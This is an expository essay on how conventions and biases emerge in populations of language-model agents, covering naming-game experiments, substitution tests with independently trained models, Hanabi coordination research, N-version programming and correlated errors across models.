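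To test whether models recognise the game, Barrie and Törnberg showed the original prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. GPT-4.1 labelled the answers, and the researchers checked its labels by hand. Most models identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. They were less reliable on global convergence, though many predicted that too. Barrie and Törnberg think that changing the letters to unfamiliar symbols would not help, because a model could still recognise the game's structure.

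They also objected that, on their reading of the simulation code, agents that matched on a word cut their list down to that word, which makes later matches on it more likely by construction. The original researchers, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that this update rule is a standard part of the naming game, and that pairs that stick to their own words can make it harder for the whole population to agree.

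Flint Ashery and colleagues based their main argument on asking models whether they were facing one player or a whole population. Every model answered "one player" every time. Repeating the first successful word forever makes sense in a two-player game, but in a population different pairs would succeed with different words, and the group would never agree if everyone kept their own. The advice that models gave when asked about the game therefore cannot explain how the group reached consensus. The agents must also have adjusted to later partners.

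The reply also cited results that would be strange if the models were following a memorised script. Committed agents could overturn a letter the population had settled on, a population of Llama-3.1 agents could abandon its letter without any pressure, and the favoured letter differed between models. These results are evidence against a script that ends on a particular letter. They are weaker evidence against a general rule learned from training text, such as "do what your recent partners did", because an agent following that rule would also give way to a persistent minority.

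In a later study, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran five kinds of social experiment on twelve open-weight models and separately asked the models whether they recognised each experiment. Recognition did not predict any of the behaviour he measured, but his naming game showed another way a group can look more social than it is.

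Six of the models reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which Bin Tareaf's criterion could detect one. In the five models for which he had kept the trajectories, the first twenty interactions were all matches on the first name in the list, so the agents could hardly have negotiated the choice. He at first concluded that the models were retrieving a known result, then noticed that he had shown every agent the ten names in the same order. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions, so some negotiation took place. They still settled on the same name as before, which means they shared a preference for the name itself. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long.

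Ashery and colleagues shuffled their lists at every interaction, so list order cannot explain their results. Bin Tareaf's groups are more like the populations that chose "A". The groups agreed quickly because most of their agreement existed before the agents met.

Barrie and Törnberg's objection still applies to where the policy came from. Models may be so ready to coordinate because they were trained on text about coordination, and watching them play can't show whether that is the reason. But textbooks on coordination games give no reason to prefer M to Q, and a shared habit of coordinating doesn't explain why two runs of the same model end on different letters. The source of the habit matters for a substitution test mainly because other companies' models were trained on the same textbooks, so a substitute from another developer may well be just as ready to coordinate.

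### When a group departs from its members' first choice

So far, an agent's first choice has served as the measure of what it brings from training. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that this measure can be badly misleading. They compared an agent's preference before any interaction with the choice that a population of copies eventually settles on. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, which they call Qwen. Agents played the naming game with eleven pairs of words that earlier work had linked to social bias, including {her, his} and {straight, gay}. In the main comparison, each population had 24 agents built from the same model, and each agent remembered its last five interactions.

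The researchers simulated the agents from policy tables instead of querying a model for every move. With two words, a remembered interaction has four possible forms, depending on what the agent said and what its partner said. Memories of between zero and five interactions therefore number

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365.

For each of these memories they took the scores that the model gave to the two words and turned them into probabilities.

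The study's preprint, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), reports a check of this shortcut on Phi-4. For each of 64 memories of three interactions, the researchers compared the stored probability with 1,000 live answers. Four differed significantly at the 5% level, when chance would produce about three. The simulation only removes the oldest interaction from memory, once the memory is full. It has no rule that deletes competing words, yet nearly all populations still reach agreement, so Barrie and Törnberg's complaint about the update rule does not apply to these results.

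Flint and colleagues ran each combination of model and word pair 1,000 times and found three kinds of departure from the agents' first choice:

- In amplification, the group favours the word that its members already preferred, but more strongly. With {American, Mexican}, Llama and GPT-4o agents leaned towards "Mexican" at first, and their populations chose it more often than that lean would suggest.
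- In induction, members with no initial preference form a group that has one. The same two models were neutral between "White" and "African", but their populations favoured "African".
- In reversal, the group favours the word that its members initially liked less. Agents from both models preferred "straight" to "gay" before interacting, and most of their populations settled on "gay".

A simpler naming game, in which each agent's preference is fixed regardless of memory, produces amplification but not induction or reversal. Those two require an agent's preference to change with what it remembers. The policy table that Ashery and colleagues published for Llama-3.1 shows how this can begin. An agent that said M and heard Q, then said Q and heard M, chose M next 84.8% of the time, while an agent with the opposite experience chose Q only 45.1% of the time. If the model treated the letters alike,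 the two figures would be equal. Averaged over likely memories, the choice between the letters was still statistically even at an agent's second interaction, but by the third it leaned towards M.

Given the pair {her, his}, populations of Qwen and Phi-4 settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although single agents from the four models had nearly the same tendencies when their memories were empty. Testing only those single agents would have given a researcher no reason to expect this split. The models differed in how they respond to memories that an agent acquires only by playing.

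### Why first choices can matter so little

Flint and colleagues explained the results with a mean-field equation, which describes a population so large that chance differences between individual agents average out. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state k. The equation is

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after it meets an agent in state j. Such agents meet at rate xᵢxⱼ, so the double sum is the rate at which agents enter state k. The term −xₖ subtracts the rate at which they leave it. Every Pₖ(i, j) follows from the policy table, because the table gives the chance that each agent says each word, and the two agents' words determine the next memory.

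A version with a one-interaction memory is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose agents choose between the words A and B, and always repeat the matched word after a match. After a mismatch, an agent that said A says A again with probability u, and an agent that said B switches to A with probability v. Let a be the share of A among all words agents say.

Two agents then both say A with probability a², and each will say A next time. An agent says A and hears B with probability a(1 − a), and it says B and hears A with the same probability. The share of A after another interaction is therefore a² + a(1 − a)(u + v). Subtracting the current share a gives the rate of change:

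da/dt = (u + v − 1) a(1 − a).

Since a(1 − a) is positive whenever both words are in use, the sign depends only on u + v. A large population moves towards A if the sum is above 1 and towards B if it is below 1. The agents' first choice sets the starting value of a but does not affect the direction.

Suppose that 60% of agents say A at first, with u = 0.2 and v = 0.7. The sum is 0.9, so a large population ends up using B, despite its members' initial preference for A. Agents usually switch after a mismatch, but those that said A switch slightly more often (80% of the time, compared with 70% for those that said B), and over many interactions this difference decides the outcome.

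Under the same policy, pairs of agents settle on A slightly more often than on B, while large populations choose B every time. At a pair's first meeting, both agents say A with probability 0.36 and both say B with probability 0.16, and either match is permanent. They mismatch with probability 0.48. After a mismatch, the next meeting produces a match on A with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and a match on B with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so mismatches eventually end in A about 37% of the time. A pair therefore settles on A with probability 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.37, or about 54%.

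Flint and colleagues found this kind of change in a real policy. Llama agents initially preferred "straight", but groups of six or more came to favour "gay". Smaller groups did not show this reversal.

Longer memories can also give a policy two stable outcomes, which the one-interaction version cannot have. Flint and colleagues tested whether an agreement was stable by calculating whether a small disturbance would shrink or grow. In the preprint's figures, agreement on either word was stable for all eleven word pairs with GPT-4o and with Phi-4. With Llama, usually only one of the two agreements was stable. Large Llama populations never reached full agreement on two of the pairs. With {less, more}, for instance, both agreements were unstable, and the population kept using a mixture of the two words.

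### How group size reduces the role of history

When a group starts with empty memories, its size largely determines how much its history can matter. In a small group, a few lucky matches can put one word into most members' memories, and everyone soon agrees on it. In a large group, such accidents cancel out, and the shared policy's slight but steady bias has time to take effect.

GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" show the whole transition. The table's middle column gives Flint and colleagues' results. The last column gives the probability that two separate groups end on the same word, calculated from those results as p² + (1 − p)², where p is the probability that a group ends on "African".

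| Agents in the group | Share of runs that ended on "African" | Chance that two separate groups agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.720 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.981 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 100% |

Two groups of three agree barely more often than two coin tosses would, so a researcher who knows the model still can't predict much about what a particular group will do. Two groups of 1,000 always agree, even though no member of one has met a member of the other, and someone who saw only the final result might think one group had copied its word from the other.

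The population size at which the outcome becomes certain varies greatly. Two Llama agents are enough with {short, tall}, but Qwen populations could still end on either word of {Black, White} at sizes approaching 10,000. A researcher would therefore have to find the threshold separately for each model and each behaviour. The general pattern seems robust, since it persisted when the payoffs, memory length or output randomness changed. Induction and the growth of bias with group size also persisted when agents could add a short reason for each choice.

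### Absent from one agent, inherited from the model

Flint and colleagues write that collective bias is more than a simple reflection of individual tendencies. That is true if an agent's tendency means its first choice. GPT-4o agents have no initial preference between "White" and "African", so nobody could predict the result for 1,000 agents from a single agent's first choice. But the simulation consisted only of one model's policy table, a rule for pairing agents and random draws. With 1,000 agents, the random draws no longer affected which word won, so the policy alone determined the outcome, given the pairing rule.

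A result can therefore be inherited from the model even if it doesn't appear in any one agent's initial behaviour. Researchers can easily mistake its absence there for evidence that the group produced the result independently of its members' training. To support that claim, they would have to show that the same policy could have led to a different result if the group's past had been different. Groups of three GPT-4o agents meet this condition, because about 40% of them end on "White", but groups of 1,000 that start with empty memories do not.

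The substitution test has a gap even when an experimenter measures newcomers before they join. Suppose a population of 1,000 GPT-4o agents has settled on "African", and the experimenter replaces them one by one with fresh copies. Tested alone, each copy chooses about evenly between the words, but after some time in the group it nearly always says "African". The experimenter can rightly conclude that newcomers learn the word from the group, so it is a collective strategy in the sense that members pass it on. But if the experimenter erased every memory and let the population start again, the agents would settle on "African" again. The group's past therefore explains how each newcomer learned the word, but not why the group chose "African".

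History can still matter in a large population if the less favoured word is already established. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* started populations of 10,000 agents with memories full of that word and measured how many committed agents it took to overturn it. When any agent could meet any other, the median share of committed agents needed was 10% for GPT-4o, 23% for Qwen and 26% for Phi-4, but only 0.2% for Llama. A large GPT-4o population would rarely arrive at the disfavoured word by itself but will usually keep it once established, so planting such a word is a useful check. A Llama population will often abandon the word when very few agents are committed to the alternative.

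The pattern of contacts can also matter, even when the group is too large for chance to affect the result. In that study, 42 combinations of model and word pair reached agreement in every run, and in 40 of them the same word won on every network. One of the two exceptions was GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he". With 100,000 agents, "she" won every run when any agent could meet any other, and "he" won every run when each agent had only four fixed partners. The agents had the same policy in both cases, so the difference came from the pattern of contacts.

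With the pair {young, old}, large Llama populations never agreed when partners were random, but always did when each agent kept the same four partners. The agreement disappeared when the researchers reshuffled partners before every interaction. It depended on partners building up a history with each other, which no test of a single agent could reveal.

Each of these populations consisted of copies of one model, a limit that Flint and colleagues acknowledge for their own study. They suggest that populations that mix different models, which other researchers have since tried in naming games, may behave in richer ways. With only one model in each group, they could show how much of an outcome a shared policy can explain, but not whether a convention would survive if members with a different policy joined.

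## Independently trained substitutes

One remedy is to use independent substitutes, which are replacements whose training shares as little as possible with that of the agents already in the group, such as models from another developer. Their policies should not resemble the incumbents' policies merely because of shared training, as a copy's might. If the ten report writers put the recommendation first because of how one company trained their model, a writer that runs on an unrelated model has no particular reason to do the same.

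Suppose the new writer uses another layout when it works alone and switches to the odd one after a month in the office. This result is evidence that it learned the layout there, but it is not conclusive, because models from different developers can share habits, including habits that appear only in groups. For example, GPT-4o groups and Llama groups both drifted towards "African".

If the new writer keeps its own layout, the old layout may well have come from the old agents' training. But an independently trained model differs from the old agents in much more than its habits. It may misread the files in the shared folder, give less weight to what the other agents do, or be worse at writing reports. The test needs a substitute that differs from the old agents more than a copy does, but an independently trained model may differ too much.

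### Qwen groups with two outsiders

Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, tested how well agents of different lineages can share a convention. They mixed the groups from the start and did not replace any agents midway, so the experiment is not a substitution test, but it measures an ability that every substitute needs.

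Groups of ten agents played a naming game for 200 rounds with ten made-up labels, such as "sol" and "vel". Each agent's prompt showed its last three rounds. In every group, eight agents ran on Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The other two ran on two more small Qwen models (7 billion parameters), two TinyLlama models (1.1 billion) or two Yi models (6 billion).

The researchers also varied which agents met. One rule paired agents at random, and three others paired agents that differed in some way. The table shows how many of three runs reached stable agreement, meaning that all ten agents gave the same label in each of the last 20 rounds.

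| Model in the two places | Random partners | Partners from different clusters of preferences | Partners that last said different labels | Partners with moderately different preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TinyLlama | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Yi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under a fifth rule, which paired only agents with similar preferences, no group agreed, not even the all-Qwen group. A newcomer in such a system might rarely meet the incumbents, so its failure to pick up their convention would be weak evidence about either.

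Nine of the 12 runs in the table for groups with Yi reached full agreement at some point, but only one finished in agreement and none held it through the last 20 rounds. Agreement in the other groups depended on more than common habits. When Saab and Abdallah removed the record of past rounds from the prompts, none of 75 runs reached full agreement in any round.

Each entry in the table rests on only three runs. A group that reached stable agreement 37% of the time would still do so in all three runs about one time in 20. The contrast looks firmer across the four pairing rules, since the all-Qwen group succeeded in all 12 runs and the group with Yi in none. However, runs that share a random seed are not fully independent.

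### Why the Yi agents kept their own word

Another group had six Qwen agents, two Yi agents and two TinyLlama agents. Under three of the pairing rules, including random pairing, every run ended with the eight Qwen and TinyLlama agents saying "sol" and the two Yi agents saying "vel".

The Yi agents met the majority often. Under each of these rules, they saw a partner from another family use a different label roughly a thousand times, but they used that label in the next round in only 1.5% to 3.0% of cases. An agent picking at random from ten labels would have matched its partner's label about 10% of the time, so the Yi agents were keeping to their own label rather than just answering erratically. The other agents switched about as rarely, adopting a Yi agent's label in 0.4% to 5.7% of cases.

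Yi agents coordinate well among themselves. In Saab and Abdallah's all-Yi groups, with random partners and a memory of past rounds, 17 of 18 runs ended in full agreement. Yi also has no fixed preference for "vel". With an empty memory, its preferences were spread over many labels, and its favourite changed with the vocabulary and the order of the list. An experimenter who had tested Yi agents individually and in all-Yi groups would have had no warning of the split.

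The researchers gave single agents a made-up history of three rounds that all pointed to one label. The Qwen models favoured that label in 30 of 30 trials, whether it was "sol" or "vel". Yi did so in 15 of 30 trials for "sol" and 22 of 30 for "vel", while TinyLlama did so in all 30 trials for "sol" and none for "vel". A TinyLlama agent might therefore fit easily into a group that says "sol" but never into one that says "vel", even though both words are meaningless.

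Starting with an established convention did not help a group of Qwen, Yi and TinyLlama agents agree. Saab and Abdallah filled every agent's memory with three rounds of the same label before play began, but none of the 12 runs ended in agreement. In the three runs that started with "sol" and used random partners, all ten agents agreed at some point but later stopped agreeing. Giving an independently trained substitute its predecessor's memory may therefore not be enough to make it keep a convention.

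### When a real convention fails the test

These results show how a substitution test can produce a false negative, in which the test fails even though the practice belongs to the group. Suppose ten of the larger Qwen agents all say "sol" because their memories are full of it. Fresh copies would learn the word from them, but would have learned "vel" just as readily from a group that said "vel", so the group's past explains the word. If an experimenter replaced the members with Yi agents one by one, "sol" could well disappear. The experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the word had come from Qwen's weights.

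The mistake is easier to see with people. If families who speak no Welsh gradually replace the inhabitants of a Welsh village, its folk songs will probably die out, but nobody would infer that the songs were innate.

Newcomers can also temporarily disrupt the incumbents' agreement. Saab and Abdallah took groups of identical Qwen agents that had settled on "sol" and altered some members' records for ten rounds, so that the latest entry always showed "vel". All 36 groups lost their agreement during those rounds. After the researchers stopped, every group returned to "sol" and kept it for the rest of the run. A newcomer that uses the wrong word in its first rounds could have a similar effect on its partners, and an experimenter who measured too early would record a failure.

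The report-writer example shows how much false negatives can weaken the test. In that example, a collective layout had a 0.9 chance of surviving a swap, assuming that newcomers can learn it. If an independent substitute instead adopts the layout only 40% of the time, and the chance that an unrelated model arrives with it from training stays at 0.3, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.3, or about 1.3, for a pass and 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, for a failure. A researcher would move from even odds to a 57% probability of a collective strategy after a pass, or 46% after a failure, so the experiment would hardly be worth running.

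If t is the chance that the practice survives when it is a collective strategy, and d is the chance that a substitute already has it from training, the ratio is t/d for a pass and (1 − t)/(1 − d) for a failure. The next table gives both ratios for a fairly common habit and a rare one.

| Chance of survival if the practice is collective (t) | Pass, d = 0.3 | Failure, d = 0.3 | Pass, d = 0.05 | Failure, d = 0.05 |
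|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.14 | 18 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.57 | 12 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.86 | 8 | 0.63 |

If a practice is rare, a pass on the replacement test is informative even when the substitutes are poor learners, but a failure is weak evidence until the experimenter finds substitutes that can learn the practice.

### Separately trained Hanabi players

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into this kind of incompatibility years before language-model agents became common. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players learn about their own hands from a limited supply of hints, and must lay down cards in the right order to reach the maximum score of 25.

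The usual way to train agents for such games is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve agents this way, using three random seeds for each of four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 in cross-play, where agents from separate training runs play together.

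Agents that train together can adopt arbitrary conventions, and agents from another training run will often adopt different ones. For example, one agent used a hint about the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

A substitution test on one of these pairs would fail badly, and the failure would correctly show that the code was in the agents' weights. The agents had worked out the code together during training, not during the games under test. Their policies were fixed after training, so they could not learn a new partner's code. An agent that can learn from its partners during play might have lost the first few games and then caught up.

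Hu and colleagues introduced a training method called Other-Play to make agents less dependent on such codes. They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Strangers who pick at random among the nine better levers match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. If both instead choose the 0.9-point lever because it is the only one that stands out, they get 0.9 every time. Self-play agents learned to pull one of the 1-point levers and failed when paired with agents from other training runs, while Other-Play agents chose the 0.9-point lever.

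In Hanabi, Other-Play shuffles the card colours separately for each agent during training, so a code that relies on a particular colour stops working. This raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. When the agents were also trained to predict which of their cards they could play, the cross-play score reached 22.07, while their score with the partners they had trained with stayed at about 24. Twenty members of a board game club also scored higher with the best Other-Play agent, averaging 15.75 points compared with 9.15 with a self-play agent.

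Other-Play did less well with more players. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), which introduced a rival method, reports that Other-Play agents in three-player Hanabi scored 23.98 with themselves and 17.36 with agents from other training runs. Training with a wider range of partners has not reliably solved the problem either. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents and got poor cross-play scores. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) write that methods based on partner diversity often fail to generalise to unfamiliar partners.

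A simpler change worked well in two-player Hanabi. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) used a standard training method that gives agents a bonus for keeping their choices varied. With a small bonus, agents scored 24.51 when paired with themselves and 15.45 when paired with agents from other training runs. A bonus five times as large nearly closed the gap, giving scores of 24.48 and 24.45.

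### Compatible because they are alike

The agents that succeeded in Hanabi would make poor independent substitutes, even though they came from separate training runs, because a newcomer that arrives with the incumbents' policy is nearly a copy of them. Forkel and colleagues also proved that in an idealised version of the training process, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, whatever its starting point. In practice, the agents from separate runs were at least similar enough to understand each other immediately.

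A substitution test needs a newcomer that behaves differently from the incumbents at first but can learn from them. A high cross-play score at the first meeting can't show that the newcomer can learn, and may even be a sign that it had little to learn.

Using a separate implementation does not guarantee that a substitute will be harder to coordinate with, either. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained Other-Play agents for the card game Yokai with 11 versions of the code, which differed in technical details such as network design and learning schedule. Agents from different versions scored 4.85 together on average, which was not significantly different from the 4.89 scored by agents from the same version with different random seeds. This result covers one training method and one game.

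The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) distinguishes zero-shot coordination, where partners that have not interacted before come from the same training algorithm, from ad-hoc teamplay, where they may come from different ones. Putting another company's model into a group is ad-hoc teamplay, so the scores that Other-Play and its successors achieved with partners trained by the same algorithm give little indication of how well that model will coordinate.

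### Language models from different developers

Language models paired for the first time can also have incompatible codes. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, but the two have not agreed what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees the pair a total of 5.

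The researchers asked five models from different developers to write programs that could play both roles. Each program scored well with itself, averaging 9.75. Programs by different models scored −0.51 together, far worse than the guaranteed 5. Many programs relied on alphabetical order, so "cat" went with "off" or "on" depending on whether the model sorted the words or treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1.

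Programs written by the same model did not always match either. Pairs of programs that Gemini 3 Pro wrote on separate occasions scored a perfect 10, while pairs by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5. There were only three such pairs for each model, but they illustrate that a fresh copy can differ from its predecessor when an arbitrary choice is made by chance.

Mixed teams may do better in longer games. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports Hanabi games in which one Grok 3 Mini agent joined teams of o4-mini agents. Grok 3 Mini had scored 14.9 with copies of itself and o4-mini 11.3, and the mixed teams scored between the two. This evidence is preliminary, but it contrasts sharply with the drop from 23.97 to 2.52. The models may have done better because they could reason about the hints during play, or because they had all been trained on text about Hanabi.

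It also matters whether a newcomer can work out a convention from what it sees. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) distinguishes conventions tied to one training run from signals that a new partner can recover independently. A newcomer can see a report's layout by opening the shared folder, but it can't see what a light or a colour hint means until someone has acted on it. Independently trained substitutes therefore provide a fairer test of practices that leave readable traces than of those that don't.

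### Checks to run before a swap

Before the substitutes join, an experimenter can reduce the risk of a false negative by testing whether they can do the task, understand the information the group gives them, and pick up a convention from examples.

**Capability.** The experimenter can group several substitutes together and see whether they complete the task and settle on any convention. If they can't, their failure in the real group will reveal little. General ability is a poor predictor of whether they can. In the cat and dog game, Hayler and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B usually took the safe option, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking kept sending signals its partner could not interpret.

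Substitutes that succeed in a group of their own can still fail in another group, as the Yi agents did among Qwen agents. Qwen2.5-14B showed the reverse pattern. In Saab and Abdallah's 72 runs with groups made up only of that model, every group reached agreement and then lost it, and none held it through the last 20 rounds. Yet three agents of that model belonged to the all-Qwen group that stayed in agreement in all 12 runs.

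Differences in capability also make team scores a bad measure of whether a practice survived. If a strong player joins a weak Hanabi team, the score may rise even though the team's old hint code disappears. The experimenter should therefore track the practice directly, for example by recording how reports are laid out rather than how good they are.

Two models can respond quite differently to the same information, depending on how the software presents it. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 agents on a simulated circle. At each step, every agent read a description of where the others were and chose to move forward, stay or move back, with no instruction to line up.

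Groups of GPT-5.4 mini agents lined up in all six runs when the description they received was a few summary statistics, and in none when it was a histogram. When each move was large, groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents lined up in all six runs with histograms and in none with the summary statistics. The researchers did not mix the two models, but a Claude agent that joined a GPT group and received the same statistics might well fail to follow the group, and could have done better with a histogram.

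The histograms contained different information from the summary, so format alone may not explain the reversal. In a separate check, Ezaki and colleagues gave GPT the same numbers either as text or as a table. Its choices changed noticeably in some of the 48 recorded situations, but the researchers measured no difference in more than half. Adding irrelevant text had a larger effect.

Their method is easy to adapt. The experimenter saves some situations from the group's past, shows them to the substitute in several formats, and looks for formats in which its responses change for no good reason. The effect of language is worth checking in the same way. Hayler and colleagues note that "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German, so an agent that assigns signals alphabetically would reverse its code. The choice of words can also matter, and Saab and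 Abdallah used only labels that every model in a group processes as a single unit of text.

If one format clearly suits the newcomer better, it is reasonable to use it and report the change.

**Adoption from examples.** The most direct check is to show the substitute a few examples of a convention and see whether it follows them, as Saab and Abdallah did with their three-round histories. The experimenter should run this check on separate copies and discard their memories, so that the agents joining the group have not already seen the group's practice.

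The examples should include the group's convention and at least one alternative. An agent that follows both can clearly learn from what it sees, while an agent that follows only one may already favour that convention. TinyLlama would pass a check that used only "sol", and would probably also pass the real test in a group that uses "sol". But because it never followed "vel", an experimenter could not tell how much the group contributed to that pass. Selecting substitutes with a check that uses only one convention can therefore raise d along with t and leave the test no more informative than before.

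Examples from other tasks are less useful. Hayler and colleagues showed models examples of good coordination in three other games before the cat and dog game, and several pairs still did badly, though each pair played only five games. A written principle to avoid arbitrary conventions worked much better, and every pair given it took the safe 5 points.

That instruction would ruin a substitution test. In a ten-round version of the game, where partners have time to establish a code, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 scored 95.8 and 82.7 with copies of themselves. With the instruction in their prompts, both stopped forming conventions and scored exactly 50, the score for choosing the safe option in all ten rounds. The same instruction might keep a newcomer from trying to learn the group's convention.

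Short checks can also make a substitute look more adaptable than it is. Yi followed "sol" in half of the trials with made-up histories, but in live groups it hardly ever adopted another family's label. A newcomer's memory in a live group also contains its own earlier choices, which may be one reason it sticks to them. A rehearsal would give a more realistic figure for t. A few copies of the substitute would join a practice group of agents running the incumbents' model that already follows some other arbitrary convention. If only two in five copies adopt it, the experimenter knows before the real swap that a failure will be very weak evidence.

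## How different the substitutes must be

A substitute that can learn from the group must also arrive without the group's practice, and choosing one from another developer doesn't guarantee that. Ten report writers that run on ten companies' models might all put the recommendation first when they work alone. Their diversity is nominal, meaning that their names, developers or designs differ. A substitution test needs behavioural diversity, where the agents differ in the behaviour the experimenter is testing.

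### Programs written separately

Software engineers encountered the same distinction forty years ago. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method works best if the versions fail independently, because two of them will then rarely fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They used 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the versions from one specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million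 random inputs. Twenty-three versions were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. Yet at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

Every common fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then involved versions from both universities. For example, to check whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. The students may have shared a misconception, or that part of the problem may be hard for everyone.

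Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment had worked too casually and tested too little. In their own six-version experiment at UCLA, the critics had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults detected before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that this count did not bear on independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input and the UCLA team had not reported how often its versions failed together. A NASA-led study of 20 versions, in which one of the critics took part, had also rejected independence. Years later, Cai, Lyu (one of the critics) and Vouk still called fault correlation "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features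 of N-Version Programming*.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their programs, and the evidence favours them on that point. Their critics offered no measurements of coincident failures to support their view that a stricter process would have solved the problem.

AI coding agents show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five coding tools, which ran 23 models between them and wrote in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different tools for which a correlation could be calculated, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs and 50 had a zero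 or negative correlation. Some combinations of tools therefore did produce different behaviour, but nobody could have identified them from the tools' names.

Programs can also look different without behaving differently. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Programs by different models had less similar code than programs by the same model. But majority votes among three or five programs by different models achieved only 43% to 44% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30% for programs by a single model.

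### Why separately trained models resemble each other

Language models probably have more in common than the two groups of students did. Their developers collect much of the same text from the web. Some also train a model on another model's answers (distillation), and others do so by accident because the web now contains so much machine-written text. During fine-tuning, companies show their models similar examples of helpful answers and reward similar qualities. A preference for putting the recommendation first could arise at any of these stages. It might even arise without shared training if one option stands out, like the 0.9-point lever in the Other-Play example. Such an option is a focal point in the classical theory that *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) cites.

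Two competent models will agree on right answers simply because both are right, so shared habits are easier to see in their wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On HELM they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices.

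Two models from the same company agreed on errors more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where they had the information, for architecture and size. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. An experimenter who judged independence by developer would have treated them as independent substitutes.

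High agreement can also be an accident of high accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured similarity as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of independent models with the same accuracies. Their measure treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how much probability each model gives to each option. By this measure, too, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adds a correction for questions with a wrong answer that tempts almost every model. It estimates the expected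 agreement for each pair from how the remaining models answered.

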